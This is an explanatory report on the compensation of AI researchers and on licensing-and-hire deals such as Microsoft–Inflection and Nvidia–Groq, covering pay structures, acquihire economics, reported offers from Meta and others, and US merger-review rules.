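# Why technology firms pay extreme sums for AI researchers, and whether enterprise-sales gaps explain their hiring deals

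## How AI companies hire researchers singly and in teams

Since 2024 the largest technology companies have competed for artificial intelligence (AI) researchers with pay offers reportedly worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They have also paid startups hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for technology licences while hiring away their founders and research staff. Observers disagree about why. Some say very few people know how to build the leading AI systems. Others say the buyers, or the startups, lack the means to sell AI to large organisations. The parties rarely publish terms, so most of the evidence comes from journalists and their unnamed sources, and the figures sometimes conflict.

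### The work and the employers

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. Such models are expensive to train, and few companies build them. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from a vast body of text, images or other data. They then fine-tune it on smaller, chosen datasets to give it particular skills or manners. Both stages use compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train, test and run AI models. A frontier researcher helps decide how to use that compute: which data to train on, how to design the model, which small experiments will predict the behaviour of a large training run, and what to change when a run goes wrong.

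Some of this work is closer to engineering than to science. The team that built the startup Inflection AI's models also worked with the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to assemble and tune a very large cluster of chips, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. The authority counted expertise, along with compute and data, among the main inputs to a model. It also observed that models go out of date quickly, so a company's existing technology soon loses value without a team to keep developing it.

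Seven companies appear repeatedly in this report, either hiring AI researchers or losing them to rivals. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) build AI models but grew large through other businesses, such as advertising, software, shopping and cloud computing. Nvidia designs many of the chips on which the others train their models. AI models are the main business of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Partners can also compete for staff. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI since 2019, yet during a leadership crisis there in November 2023 it proposed to hire OpenAI's briefly ousted chief executive and many of his colleagues, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI.

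### What a pay package contains

A package is everything an employer promises a recruit over several years. In very large packages, salary is often the smallest part. A signing bonus is cash for joining. Most of the rest is usually shares in the employer, which vest, or become the employee's own, on a schedule. An employee who leaves early loses any unvested shares, and the contract may also require them to repay some or all of the signing bonus.

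Engineers who joined large companies when their startups were bought out typically had a vesting period of three or four years, the law professor John Coyle said in Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012). By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, who left Inflection to run Microsoft's consumer AI division, was to receive salary, performance bonuses and Microsoft shares vesting over ten years, according to Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*. Founders who already own shares may have to earn them again. Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for startups, describes buyers who pay partly in their own stock and then ask key people to "revest" it, so that much of the money depends on their staying.

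All this makes a headline figure hard to interpret. A newspaper could fairly call each of the three invented offers below a "$100 million" offer. The shares vest in equal parts over four years, and their price does not change.

| What the "$100 million" is | Yearly salary | Signing bonus | Shares over four years | First-year pay | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four-year total | $1m | $20m | $76m | $40m | $100m |
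| The first year's pay | $1m | $20m | $316m | $100m | $340m |
| The signing bonus | $1m | $100m | $76m | $120m | $180m |

The most generous offer is worth more than three times the least generous. Even the smallest total depends on how long the researcher stays and on the share price. Suppose the researcher with the $100 million four-year package leaves after exactly one year and must repay half the signing bonus for leaving within two. The researcher keeps $1 million in salary, $19 million in shares and $10 million of the bonus, a total of $30 million. If the researcher stays for the full term but the share price halves before the first shares vest, the package is worth $62 million. A rising share price would increase the total, and it is not always clear from reports whether the shares are valued at the date of the offer or later.

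### Why researchers can leave

Much of this hiring happens in California, where courts do not enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. Sawicki (2015) explains this rule in *Buying Teams*, citing section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code and the California Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*. Startup engineers also do not ordinarily sign fixed-term contracts, so they can resign when they like and start work at a rival. If a rival makes an offer they prefer, their current employer can do little except match it.

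Nearly all startups have employees sign over the patent rights to what they invent in the course of their work. California enforces these agreements, except for inventions that an employee makes in free time, without the employer's resources, and unconnected with its business. So a researcher who leaves can take skill and experience but not the startup's patents. A large company that hires a whole team may therefore want an agreement with the startup, even though it doesn't need the startup's permission to hire.

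### Three ways to take on a team

The simplest way is ordinary hiring. A company approaches researchers one at a time or as a group and pays only those who accept, so their old employer and its investors get nothing.

In an acquihire, a company buys the whole startup mainly to employ its staff, then usually drops the product. Sawicki describes the price as split into two pools, one paying the engineers for their future work and the other paying the startup's shareholders for their shares. Such deals used to be small. Coyle's interviewees in 2012 had seen prices from $200,000 to $50 million, and one guessed at a median of $3 million to $6 million.

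In a licensing-and-hire deal, a large firm hires a startup's key people and pays the startup for a licence to its technology, but the startup's ownership doesn't change. The licence is often non-exclusive, so the startup may license the same technology to others. The startup can pass the fee on to its shareholders, and the remaining company continues under new leaders. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) calls these deals "pracquisitions" because they are "practically an acquisition". Because nobody buys the company, the deal can avoid the merger review that an acquisition of that size would normally face.

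Hutchinson thinks this form treats investors worse than an acquihire does. In an acquihire every shareholder gets the same price per share, but here the gains often go mainly to the founders and engineers who move. *The HALO Effect* (short for "hire and license out"), a 2025 essay by Kevin Kwok on Kwokchain, takes nearly the opposite view. Kwok argues that the parties have so far set the licence fee at about the price of an acquisition and shared it among investors and employees, including employees who stay behind. He concedes that recipients keep less of the same headline price because the payout is taxed as income, not as a capital gain. The two accounts are hard to test against each other because nobody knows what these startups would have sold for in an ordinary acquisition.

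### Why buy a startup when its engineers are free to leave?

Acquihires puzzled legal scholars even before AI researchers became so expensive, because buyers kept paying startup investors who had no legal claim on the engineers' future work. Suppose a buyer spends $6 million on a team's pay and $4 million on the startup's shares. The buyer evidently thinks the team is worth $10 million. If it hired the engineers directly for $8 million, it would save $2 million and they would earn $2 million more.

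Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, interviewed entrepreneurs, investors, lawyers and representatives of the buyers, and concluded that engineers sell their company instead of just quitting mainly because of social norms. An engineer who walks out on investors may later want to found another company. The old investors will refuse to fund it and will warn others who ask for a reference. "VCs [venture capitalists] don't sue their founders. They keep a list," one interviewee told the two professors, as quoted by Primack (2012) in *Attack of the acqui-hires*. Milder penalties included not being invited to parties, in a community where engineers and investors are often neighbours. Some engineers also felt loyal to their first backers, and selling a company to Google looks better for a founder than abandoning it.

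Acquihires could also lower engineers' taxes, because part of what they received counted as a capital gain, which is taxed less than wages. However, Polsky told Primack that the tax authorities had a strong argument for treating most of it as ordinary income. Coyle and Polsky also drew on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Engineers tend to see the investors' share as a gain they never had, so giving it up hurts less than paying the same sum out of pocket.

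The buyers went along because they wanted to stay on good terms with venture capitalists who might later have something more valuable to sell. They could also pay newcomers more than existing staff and attribute the difference to the purchase of a company. Gabor Cselle, whose email startup Google bought in 2010, told the Carnegie Council's interviewer that an acquihired engineer might cost around $750,000 a year, compared with $250,000 for an ordinary one. Sawicki doubts that the excuse would work for long, since the existing engineers can see the buyer throwing away the assets it supposedly paid for.

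Sawicki's larger objection concerns patents. He traced 63 acquihires from 2011 and 2012 and found that patent rights almost always passed to the buyer along with the engineers, which a simple hire could not have achieved. Patents therefore probably mattered, though Sawicki acknowledges that this doesn't settle whether buyers wanted them to protect against lawsuits or to hold the team together.

Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2025), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, show with a theoretical model that a firm may want to buy a startup and shut it down because the startup is its main competitor for the same specialists. The buyer then has monopsony power, meaning it is a dominant enough employer to hold down wages. PYMNTS's *Anticompetitive Effects of Acquihires* (2025) extends the argument to deals in which the startup survives, arguing that paying off investors can cost less than outbidding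 the startup for its workers. The theoretical model shows that this could happen, but not that it explains any particular deal. It also seems to fit the most sought-after AI researchers poorly, because they can still turn to several rich employers after any one startup has gone.

Most of the startups that Coyle and Polsky studied could not have raised more money, so a sale spared everyone the embarrassment of a failure. Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for dividing the price between engineers and investors, but they predicted that a rule would emerge under which investors got their money back. Eleven years later the Inflection deal came close to that outcome, at more than a hundred times the price of a typical acquihire.

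### Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024

Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board. Its product was Pi, a free chatbot that aimed to be friendly and emotionally perceptive. In June 2023 the company raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and others, bringing its total funding to $1.525 billion, according to Inflection AI (2023). Investors valued it at $4 billion at the time. But the CMA found that Inflection had been unable to materially increase its user numbers or sustain them. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) reported that Suleyman admitted the company had not found an effective business model.

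On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 staff. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. Microsoft told the CMA that each person had resigned and accepted an individual offer, and that the offers did not depend on a minimum number of people accepting. It also said it had no interest in buying Inflection outright, because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not need Pi's users or brand.

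Four agreements with the startup accompanied the job offers. The CMA lists them in its published decision but redacts the sums, so the figures come from press reports.

The largest was a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, for which Microsoft paid $620 million. Bloomberg got that figure from an unnamed source, and both companies later confirmed it to Fast Company. The licence allowed Microsoft to offer Inflection's models to customers of Azure, its cloud computing service. A Microsoft source told The Information, the technology news site that first reported the price, that the company also wanted some protection from lawsuits if Inflection's former staff went on to do similar work, according to a passage quoted in Siegler's *This is Expensive Coffee*. Microsoft similarly told the CMA that the licence let its new employees use what they knew without risking litigation.

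In the second agreement, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the mass hiring. Bloomberg reported that the price of this waiver was around $30 million, while Fast Company reported $33 million. Microsoft also increased a line of credit it had already given Inflection, which The Information put at $140 million, and eased its terms. It agreed to lend some of the departed engineers back to Inflection for a time, since the startup had few people left who understood its systems.

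None of these sums includes what Microsoft promised the people it hired. Fast Company's source put the total cost, including pay, at more than $1 billion, which would leave roughly $350 million or more for the recruits' pay packages. On those figures, Inflection and its shareholders got more of Microsoft's money than the recruits did. This counts against treating the whole price as a measure of what researchers are worth as employees, although some of the recruits were also shareholders.

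The reported payouts to Inflection's investors add up to more than Microsoft paid the company. Investors in Inflection's first large funding round, of $225 million, were to receive 1.5 times their money, and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times. The payouts would total nearly $1.77 billion ($337.5 million plus $1,430 million), but Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million. Either the remaining $1.1 billion or so came from elsewhere, or the investors never received it in cash.

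Unspent capital could account for much of the gap. The big round had closed only nine months before, and The Information thought Inflection probably still had most of the money. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* also reports that Inflection was paying investors partly from cash on hand. Siegler was less sure how much was left, since Inflection had reportedly been trying to raise funds again. The startup was also trying to shed computing capacity, and one of Bloomberg's sources said it had asked CoreWeave for a partial refund.

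Inflection may also have received less cash than the $1.3 billion it announced for the round. BNN Bloomberg noted at the time that the company did not disclose how much was money and how much came in other forms, such as credits for computing services. A supplier can cancel unused credits, and then nobody has to repay them. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* offers another reading, in which the promised returns include the value of investors' existing shares in Inflection.

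In an internal document obtained by Fast Company, Inflection expected to spend $380 million on buying back shareholders' equity, a little more than the $337.5 million due to the first-round investors. Hu and Varghese reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, that the licence fee was going to Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors at 1.5 times their stake. Greylock and Dragoneer had both invested in the first round. Perhaps Microsoft's fee mainly paid off the early investors, while the later ones relied on Inflection's remaining cash, on cancelled credits or on shares they kept. This is a guess, and it seems to conflict with the statement in *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* that investors would retain their equity. The reports cannot be reconciled as they stand, because none of them gives Inflection's bank balance or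 divides the 2023 round into cash and credits.

Inflection kept its technology and its name after the deal. Hoffman stayed on as a director, and Sean White, formerly head of research and development at Mozilla, took over as chief executive and turned the company towards business customers. In August 2024 it announced a limit on free use of Pi to save computing power. A year after the deal, Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) reported that White was pursuing practical business uses and was no longer much concerned with superintelligence. Inflection had begun to explore selling to businesses before the deal, but none of the potential customers who spoke to the CMA could name a feature that made its models more attractive than those of better-established suppliers.

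### The competing explanations

The Inflection deal alone could support several accounts of why these prices are so high and why the deals take the form they do:

- Few people have learned how to train the largest models, and much of what they know comes only from having done it, so rival companies bid against one another for the same small group.
- A company that spends billions of dollars on compute can afford an enormous package for anyone who makes that spending even slightly more productive.
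- The buyer has a capability gap, meaning that its AI models or products lag behind its rivals', and a proven team looks like the quickest way to catch up.
- The buyer has an enterprise-sales gap, meaning that it lacks the staff, customers or products needed to sell AI to large organisations, and it hires a startup's people to fill it.
- The startup has the enterprise-sales gap: it has built good technology but cannot sell enough of it to large organisations, so its founders take their team to a company that can.
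- Chief executives pay more than the business case supports because they want to lead in AI personally, or because they want to keep a researcher away from a competitor.
- Large companies license and hire in order to avoid merger review, which would explain why they do not simply buy the startups but not why they value the people so highly.

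## What researchers were offered and paid

Some of the reported sums are much better established than others. A few come from company filings or named executives, and Meta has denied several of the rest.

### Senior pay before the summer of 2025

Before Meta began its hiring campaign in June 2025, senior engineers and researchers at the leading AI companies typically earned between several hundred thousand dollars and a little over $1 million a year. Levels.fyi, a website that estimates pay from user reports, put pay for OpenAI software engineers at $238,000 for beginners and $1.34 million for the senior grade L6, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*. Its estimates for the same grades at Meta were $106,000 and $658,000.

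Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, puts pay for Meta's research scientists at $305,000 in middle grades to $581,000 in senior ones. These numbers are rough. Lutz also reports a top base salary of $440,000 for research engineers and says that shares and bonuses can double or triple the total, which would bring a research engineer to as much as $1.32 million, far above the senior scientists. AI generated the article's first draft, and an editor then checked it.

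*Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) reports that Meta had for years paid most of its named officers, the executives whose pay it must disclose, between $20 million and nearly $24 million a year. A researcher with a $100 million package spread evenly over four years would receive $25 million a year, slightly more than the top of that range. Median pay for chief executives of S&P companies was $17.1 million in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*.

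By mid-June 2025 Meta was approaching that level for some people who had built generative AI models. Two unnamed sources told the technology newsletter Newcomer that Meta's offers ranged from $8 million over four years, or $2 million a year, to $20 million a year. Press reports that year also gave a range of $3 million to $7 million for senior research scientists, but this is a market estimate and not any company's own figure.

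### The dispute over $100 million signing bonuses

On 17 June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on his brother's podcast, *Uncapped*, that Meta had made "giant offers" to many of his staff. He said these included $100 million signing bonuses and, in the fuller quotation that Lutz gives, "more than that" in annual pay. He also said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far.

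If a single offer included both $100 million on joining and over $100 million a year, as Altman's words literally suggest, it would be worth more than $500 million over four years. That is far above anything reported for the people who joined Meta that summer. He may have been combining offers made to different people.

On 20 June Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told CNBC that Altman had "neglected to mention that he's countering those offers", according to Benzinga. He did not dispute that the offers were large, and he called the market rate for this level of talent "kind of unprecedented". Six days later he told a company-wide meeting, a recording or account of which reached The Verge, that "Sam is just being dishonest here", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. He objected that Altman had made it sound as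 if Meta were offering such sums to everyone. He implied that Meta might have offered that much to a few people in very senior roles, but said that the money was "all these different things" rather than a sign-on bonus, according to Bort and Temkin.

On the day of the meeting, Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers leaving OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, posted, "no, we did not get 100M sign-on, that's fake news." He declined to tell Bort and Temkin more about his new job.

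Wired then reported even larger offers from Meta, of up to $300 million over four years for top researchers, with first-year pay that could exceed $100 million, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false and said the packages had been "misrepresented all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. The summary also says that Wired did not attribute the first-year figure to anyone, and that the ten people Meta had hired from OpenAI did not receive $300 million offers. In July Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "a lot of the numbers specifically have been inaccurate" but acknowledged "an absolute premium" for the best people, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

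These statements conflict less than they seem to. Bosworth denied that $100 million offers were common and that they took the form of signing bonuses. But according to Wired, he also told staff in a leaked meeting that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation. The evidence for $100 million signing bonuses is much weaker. Altman named no recipient, and Beyer's denial covers three of the OpenAI staff who moved.

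The claim about first-year pay remains unconfirmed. Beyer's statement doesn't contradict it, because first-year pay of $100 million could combine a smaller bonus with a large block of shares. Neither Altman nor Bosworth was neutral. Altman was speaking partly to employees Meta was trying to hire, and Bosworth to thousands of employees who had received no such offer.

### Pang, Deitke and Tulloch

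In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta had agreed to pay Ruoming Pang $200 million over several years. Pang had led the Apple team that built the models behind its AI features, and Apple paid only its chief executive on that scale. The report did not come from Pang or Meta. The pay would average $50 million a year over four years or about $33 million a year over six.

The terms reported for Matt Deitke are more precise. The New York Times put his package at $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Deitke, who was 24, had dropped out of the University of Washington and worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Seattle laboratory, where he started Molmo, a project that works with images as well as text. If Meta paid the full $100 million in the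 first year, it would owe him an average of $50 million in each of the other three. Wired had described the same front-loaded pattern a month earlier, and the agreement between the two reports makes its account more believable, unless both publications relied on the same people.

The largest figure for an individual comes from an August 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called the report inaccurate, and even if the figure was right, it was a maximum and not a guaranteed sum. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later. Neither side published the terms.

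Most of the money Alexandr Wang received was for his existing stake in a company, not for his future work, though people sometimes add him to this list. Wang ran Scale AI, a startup that prepares data for training models, and Meta bought 49% of it for about $14 billion when it hired him. Bort and Temkin estimate that he received more than $100 million in cash when Scale distributed the money to its shareholders.

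Accounts of how the packages pay out also differ. Bloomberg, as summarised by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta typically ties recruits' shares to performance, may spread the vesting over more than the usual four years, and may adjust payouts according to its share price. Lutz says the shares often vest immediately. Bloomberg's account is more detailed and fits better with an employer's interest in keeping people it has paid so much to attract.

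Recruits may still have received a lot of money up front. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a later overview from DeepLearning.AI, describes large cash bonuses and payments to replace shares that recruits gave up when they left their old employers. Replacement payments make an offer look more generous than it is. A researcher who gives up $40 million in unvested shares for a $100 million package is only $60 million better off.

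### How OpenAI responded

According to Bosworth, OpenAI matched or countered some of Meta's offers, but neither company has disclosed the amounts. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that executives were "recalibrating" pay and considering other ways to reward the most valued employees.

OpenAI's pay was already rising steeply before Meta's hiring campaign in the summer of 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI's share-based pay, the accounting cost of the shares it awards to staff, grew more than fivefold in 2024 to $4.4 billion, more than the company's revenue that year. A higher valuation may account for some of the increase, because the same number of shares then costs more in the accounts.

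The firmest numbers for OpenAI come from the accounts of its British subsidiary. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that it employed an average of 110 people that year and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each. *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (Eastmoney, 2026) lists £87.3 million in wages and about £168 million in share awards, or roughly £790,000 and £1.5 million per person. The average total per person had more than doubled in a year.

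The timing would fit an effort to keep staff from leaving, but a rise in the value of OpenAI's shares could also explain the figures. They cover one small office and don't separate researchers from other staff. A few very large awards could raise the average for 110 people well above what most of them received.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Meta's published accounts are of little help here because they combine a small number of AI researchers with a very large general workforce. Anthropic's are more useful because the company is much smaller and does little except AI. It had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026, and it submitted the first public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October.

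Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That was about a third of what it spent on compute and infrastructure. The personnel spending works out to about $595,000 over six months for each of the 5,300 people employed at the end of September, or nearly $1.2 million a year. The actual average was probably higher, because the company was growing quickly and had fewer employees in the first half.

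Anthropic attributes the rise in its personnel costs to hiring, but hiring cannot explain quite all of it. The workforce grew 5.6-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while personnel costs grew 5.9-fold in just one year of that period. Unless the workforce shrank at some point, the cost per employee must also have risen. Most of the increase in personnel costs came from share-based pay, which rose by $1.9 billion, while cash pay rose by $510 million.

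These accounting costs are small compared with the shares' later value. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. The options' fixed price averaged $2.91, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so the average option was worth about $80. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million per person.

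This average may overstate the amount per current employee, because some of the shares may belong to former employees. It is also a poor guide to what a typical employee has, because the holdings are very unequal. CNBC counted at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more, while the website Hill.com estimated 600, along with up to 2,800 people with more than $10 million. If Hill.com is right and most of these people still work at Anthropic, the typical employee has around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

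Most of this wealth was still on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings. They also had some earlier chances to sell, and *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June 2026 that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion.

How much Anthropic's seven founders are paid depends heavily on how their shares are valued. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made $18 million in 2025, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, lists a salary of $654,167 and share awards that the company valued at about $13 million. These add up to less than $18 million, so that figure may include something else. Gerut calculates that the same awards would be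 worth about $330 million if the company were valued at $2 trillion.

In 2026 Anthropic raised the salaries of Amodei and his sister Daniela, its president, to $1.4 million. It also gave each of them more options and about 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest every quarter over several years. At $83 a share, the stock units alone are worth about $244 million per person, nearly the same as Deitke's reported package.

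Hundreds of Anthropic employees thus gained fortunes on the scale of Meta's most famous offers, mainly because their shares rose in value. Nobody could have been sure of that rise in the summer of 2025, but in hindsight an early employee who gave up a large block of unvested options for a $100 million package might well have lost money by moving.

### How unequal the pay is

The table converts the main figures to yearly averages. It leaves out Anthropic's holdings because they reflect several years of growth in the share price.

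| Who | Average per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta research scientists, middle to senior grades | $305,000 to $581,000 | Estimates given by Lutz |
| OpenAI software engineers at grade L6 | $1.34 million | Levels.fyi estimate, cited by Quartz |
| All staff at OpenAI's British subsidiary, 2025 | £2.3 million | Company accounts, reported by Ingham |
| Meta's offers to experienced model builders | $2 million to $20 million | Two unnamed sources, reported by Newcomer |
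| Matt Deitke | $62.5 million | The New York Times, cited by Axios |
| Meta's largest packages, according to Wired | $75 million | Cited by Axios; Meta denies it |
| Andrew Tulloch's rejected offer, at its maximum | $250 million | The Wall Street Journal; Meta disputes it |

Deitke's yearly average is more than 100 times the pay of a senior research scientist at the same company. Very few people were in his position; Bosworth spoke of "a small number of leadership roles". Even the wider group of researchers to whom Meta offered seven to nine figures numbered only in the dozens, according to a report by The Information cited in Quartz. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have spread large awards over more of their staff, although estimated holdings at Anthropic still range from a few million dollars to well over $100 million.

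### China and Israel

Chinese companies have also had a bidding war, at lower pay. Late in 2025 a large technology company offered to triple the salaries of core engineers at the leading model startups, and the startups raised pay to around 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) a year to keep them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). A year later, specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi chatbot, routinely earned that much or more in cash and shares. Recruiters said an offer below 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) was no longer competitive for a senior DeepSeek researcher. These are estimates from recruiters, who gain from high pay. Even so, 20 million yuan is near the bottom of the range Meta was offering experienced model builders in 2025, and Deitke's reported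 average is more than 20 times as high.

Sought-after AI researchers in Israel could get 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month plus share options in September 2026, according to industry sources quoted in Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). At an assumed three shekels to the dollar, that is $200,000 to $360,000 a year, excluding options. For data scientists in general, Levels.fyi users reported total pay of about 974,000 shekels a year at Meta's Israeli operation and 945,000 at Nvidia's. Globes gives no value for the options, which could be worth far more than the salary for the first employees of a successful startup.

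## The licensing-and-hire deals and why they were not ordinary acquisitions

Other large technology companies soon made deals like Microsoft's $650 million arrangement with Inflection. The biggest, between Nvidia and the chip designer Groq in December 2025, was reportedly about thirty times as large. In the table below, the terms for Adept, Character.AI and Enfabrica come from Hutchinson, and those for Groq and Poolside come mainly from Dina (2026), *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*.

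| Date | Buyer and startup | Reported sum | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept (AI models) | Fee disputed; investors got back $414m | Co-founders and much of the core engineering team | Adept, under new management |
| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI (chatbots) | $2.7bn | Noam Shazeer and several other key employees | Character.AI, with Google as an investor |
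| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI (training data) | About $14bn for a 49% stake, in place of a licence | Alexandr Wang, the chief executive | Scale AI, with 51% in other hands |
| September 2025 | Nvidia and Enfabrica (networking chips) | Over $900m in cash and shares | Rochan Sankar, the chief executive, and other key employees | Enfabrica, without its key technical staff |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq (chips for running models) | $20bn, or $17bn in one account | Jonathan Ross, the founder, with other executives and top engineers | Groq's cloud business, valued at $3.5bn in August 2026 |
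| August 2026 | Nvidia and Poolside (coding models) | $6bn for a licence and $1bn for a stake | Up to 109 employees | Poolside, still run by its founders |

Kwok, writing on Kwokchain, also includes Amazon's deal with the robotics startup Covariant and Google's with the coding startup Windsurf in this group.

Press accounts conflict over how much Amazon paid to license Adept's technology. Adept's investors got back only the $414 million they had put in, but this doesn't settle the size of the fee, because part of that money may have come from cash Adept had not yet spent, as probably happened at Inflection.

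A newsletter that Hutchinson quotes put the return for Character.AI's investors at 2.5 times their money, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 times at Inflection. The licence seems to have mattered little to Google, which mainly wanted Shazeer, a former employee. People working on AI at Google told The Wall Street Journal that they did not know what the company would do with the technology.

Groq's technology was clearly part of the attraction for Nvidia. Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained, and in August 2026 Nvidia announced full production of a product called Groq 3 LPX. The startup had been valued at $7 billion before the deal, according to *规避反垄断审查？* (许), a Chinese account of the dispute over the deal. Most reports say Nvidia paid $20 billion, but *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) gives $17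 billion, and it is not clear why the figures differ. Either sum is more than twice the earlier valuation.

Even so, two former shareholders have sued Groq's directors in Delaware, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. They allege that the directors handed over the technology and engineers without a shareholder vote or a process aimed at getting the best price.

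Less is known about who gained from the Enfabrica deal. The startup had raised about $260 million, some of it from Nvidia, so its shareholders would have made a good return if they had received the full $900 million. But that sum also includes the recruits' pay, and the split is not public.

Meta bought shares in Scale AI instead of a licence. The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) puts the price at $15 billion, slightly above the usual figure. Hutchinson thinks this kind of deal is better for the startup's investors, because a buyer that owns 49% of a company also wants it to keep its value. According to Kwok, Meta bought a minority stake in a similar deal to hire the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

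The Poolside deal is unusual because all three founders stayed. Poolside told its investors in a letter that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". The $6 billion fee works out at $55 million for each of the 109 employees with an offer from Nvidia, but that figure is a poor guide to their pay because Poolside plans to distribute the fee to investors by the end of 2027. Nvidia's $1 billion investment valued the rest of the company at $12 billion. It is unclear whether that valuation includes the undistributed $6 billion.

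Poolside's own motive had little to do with merger review. It had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips and lost the cluster when it missed the deadline, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn't Buy*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

### What companies must report in the United States

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before an acquisition above a certain size. The threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). After filing, the companies must usually wait 30 days before closing, as ITIF's *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) explains. If the agencies have concerns, they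 can extend the wait by issuing a "second request" for more information.

The Act covers purchases of voting shares, assets, and controlling interests in unincorporated businesses, and hiring is none of these. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that opposes wider filing duties, points out that an employer does not acquire workers. Each worker can refuse the offer, and nobody can transfer their employment contract without their consent.

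A non-exclusive licence also falls outside the Act. The FTC office that administers the filing rules has consistently held that such a licence is not an asset, whatever its price, because the startup can still license the same technology to others. A company therefore doesn't have to file anything when it pays $20 billion for a licence and hires the people who created the technology.

Minority stakes can also escape review, because non-voting shares do not count until their owner converts them into voting shares. The FTC (2026) complains in a request for public comment that by then the agencies are reviewing a deal that "has already eliminated a competitor from the market".

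An existing rule, Rule 801.90, might close these gaps. It directs the agencies to disregard a structure that companies adopted to avoid filing and to look at the substance of the deal. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have suggested that it may apply to licensing-and-hire deals. ICLE thinks it does not, because a typical deal lacks the recognised signs of avoidance, such as a hidden agent acting for the buyer or a single purchase split into steps.

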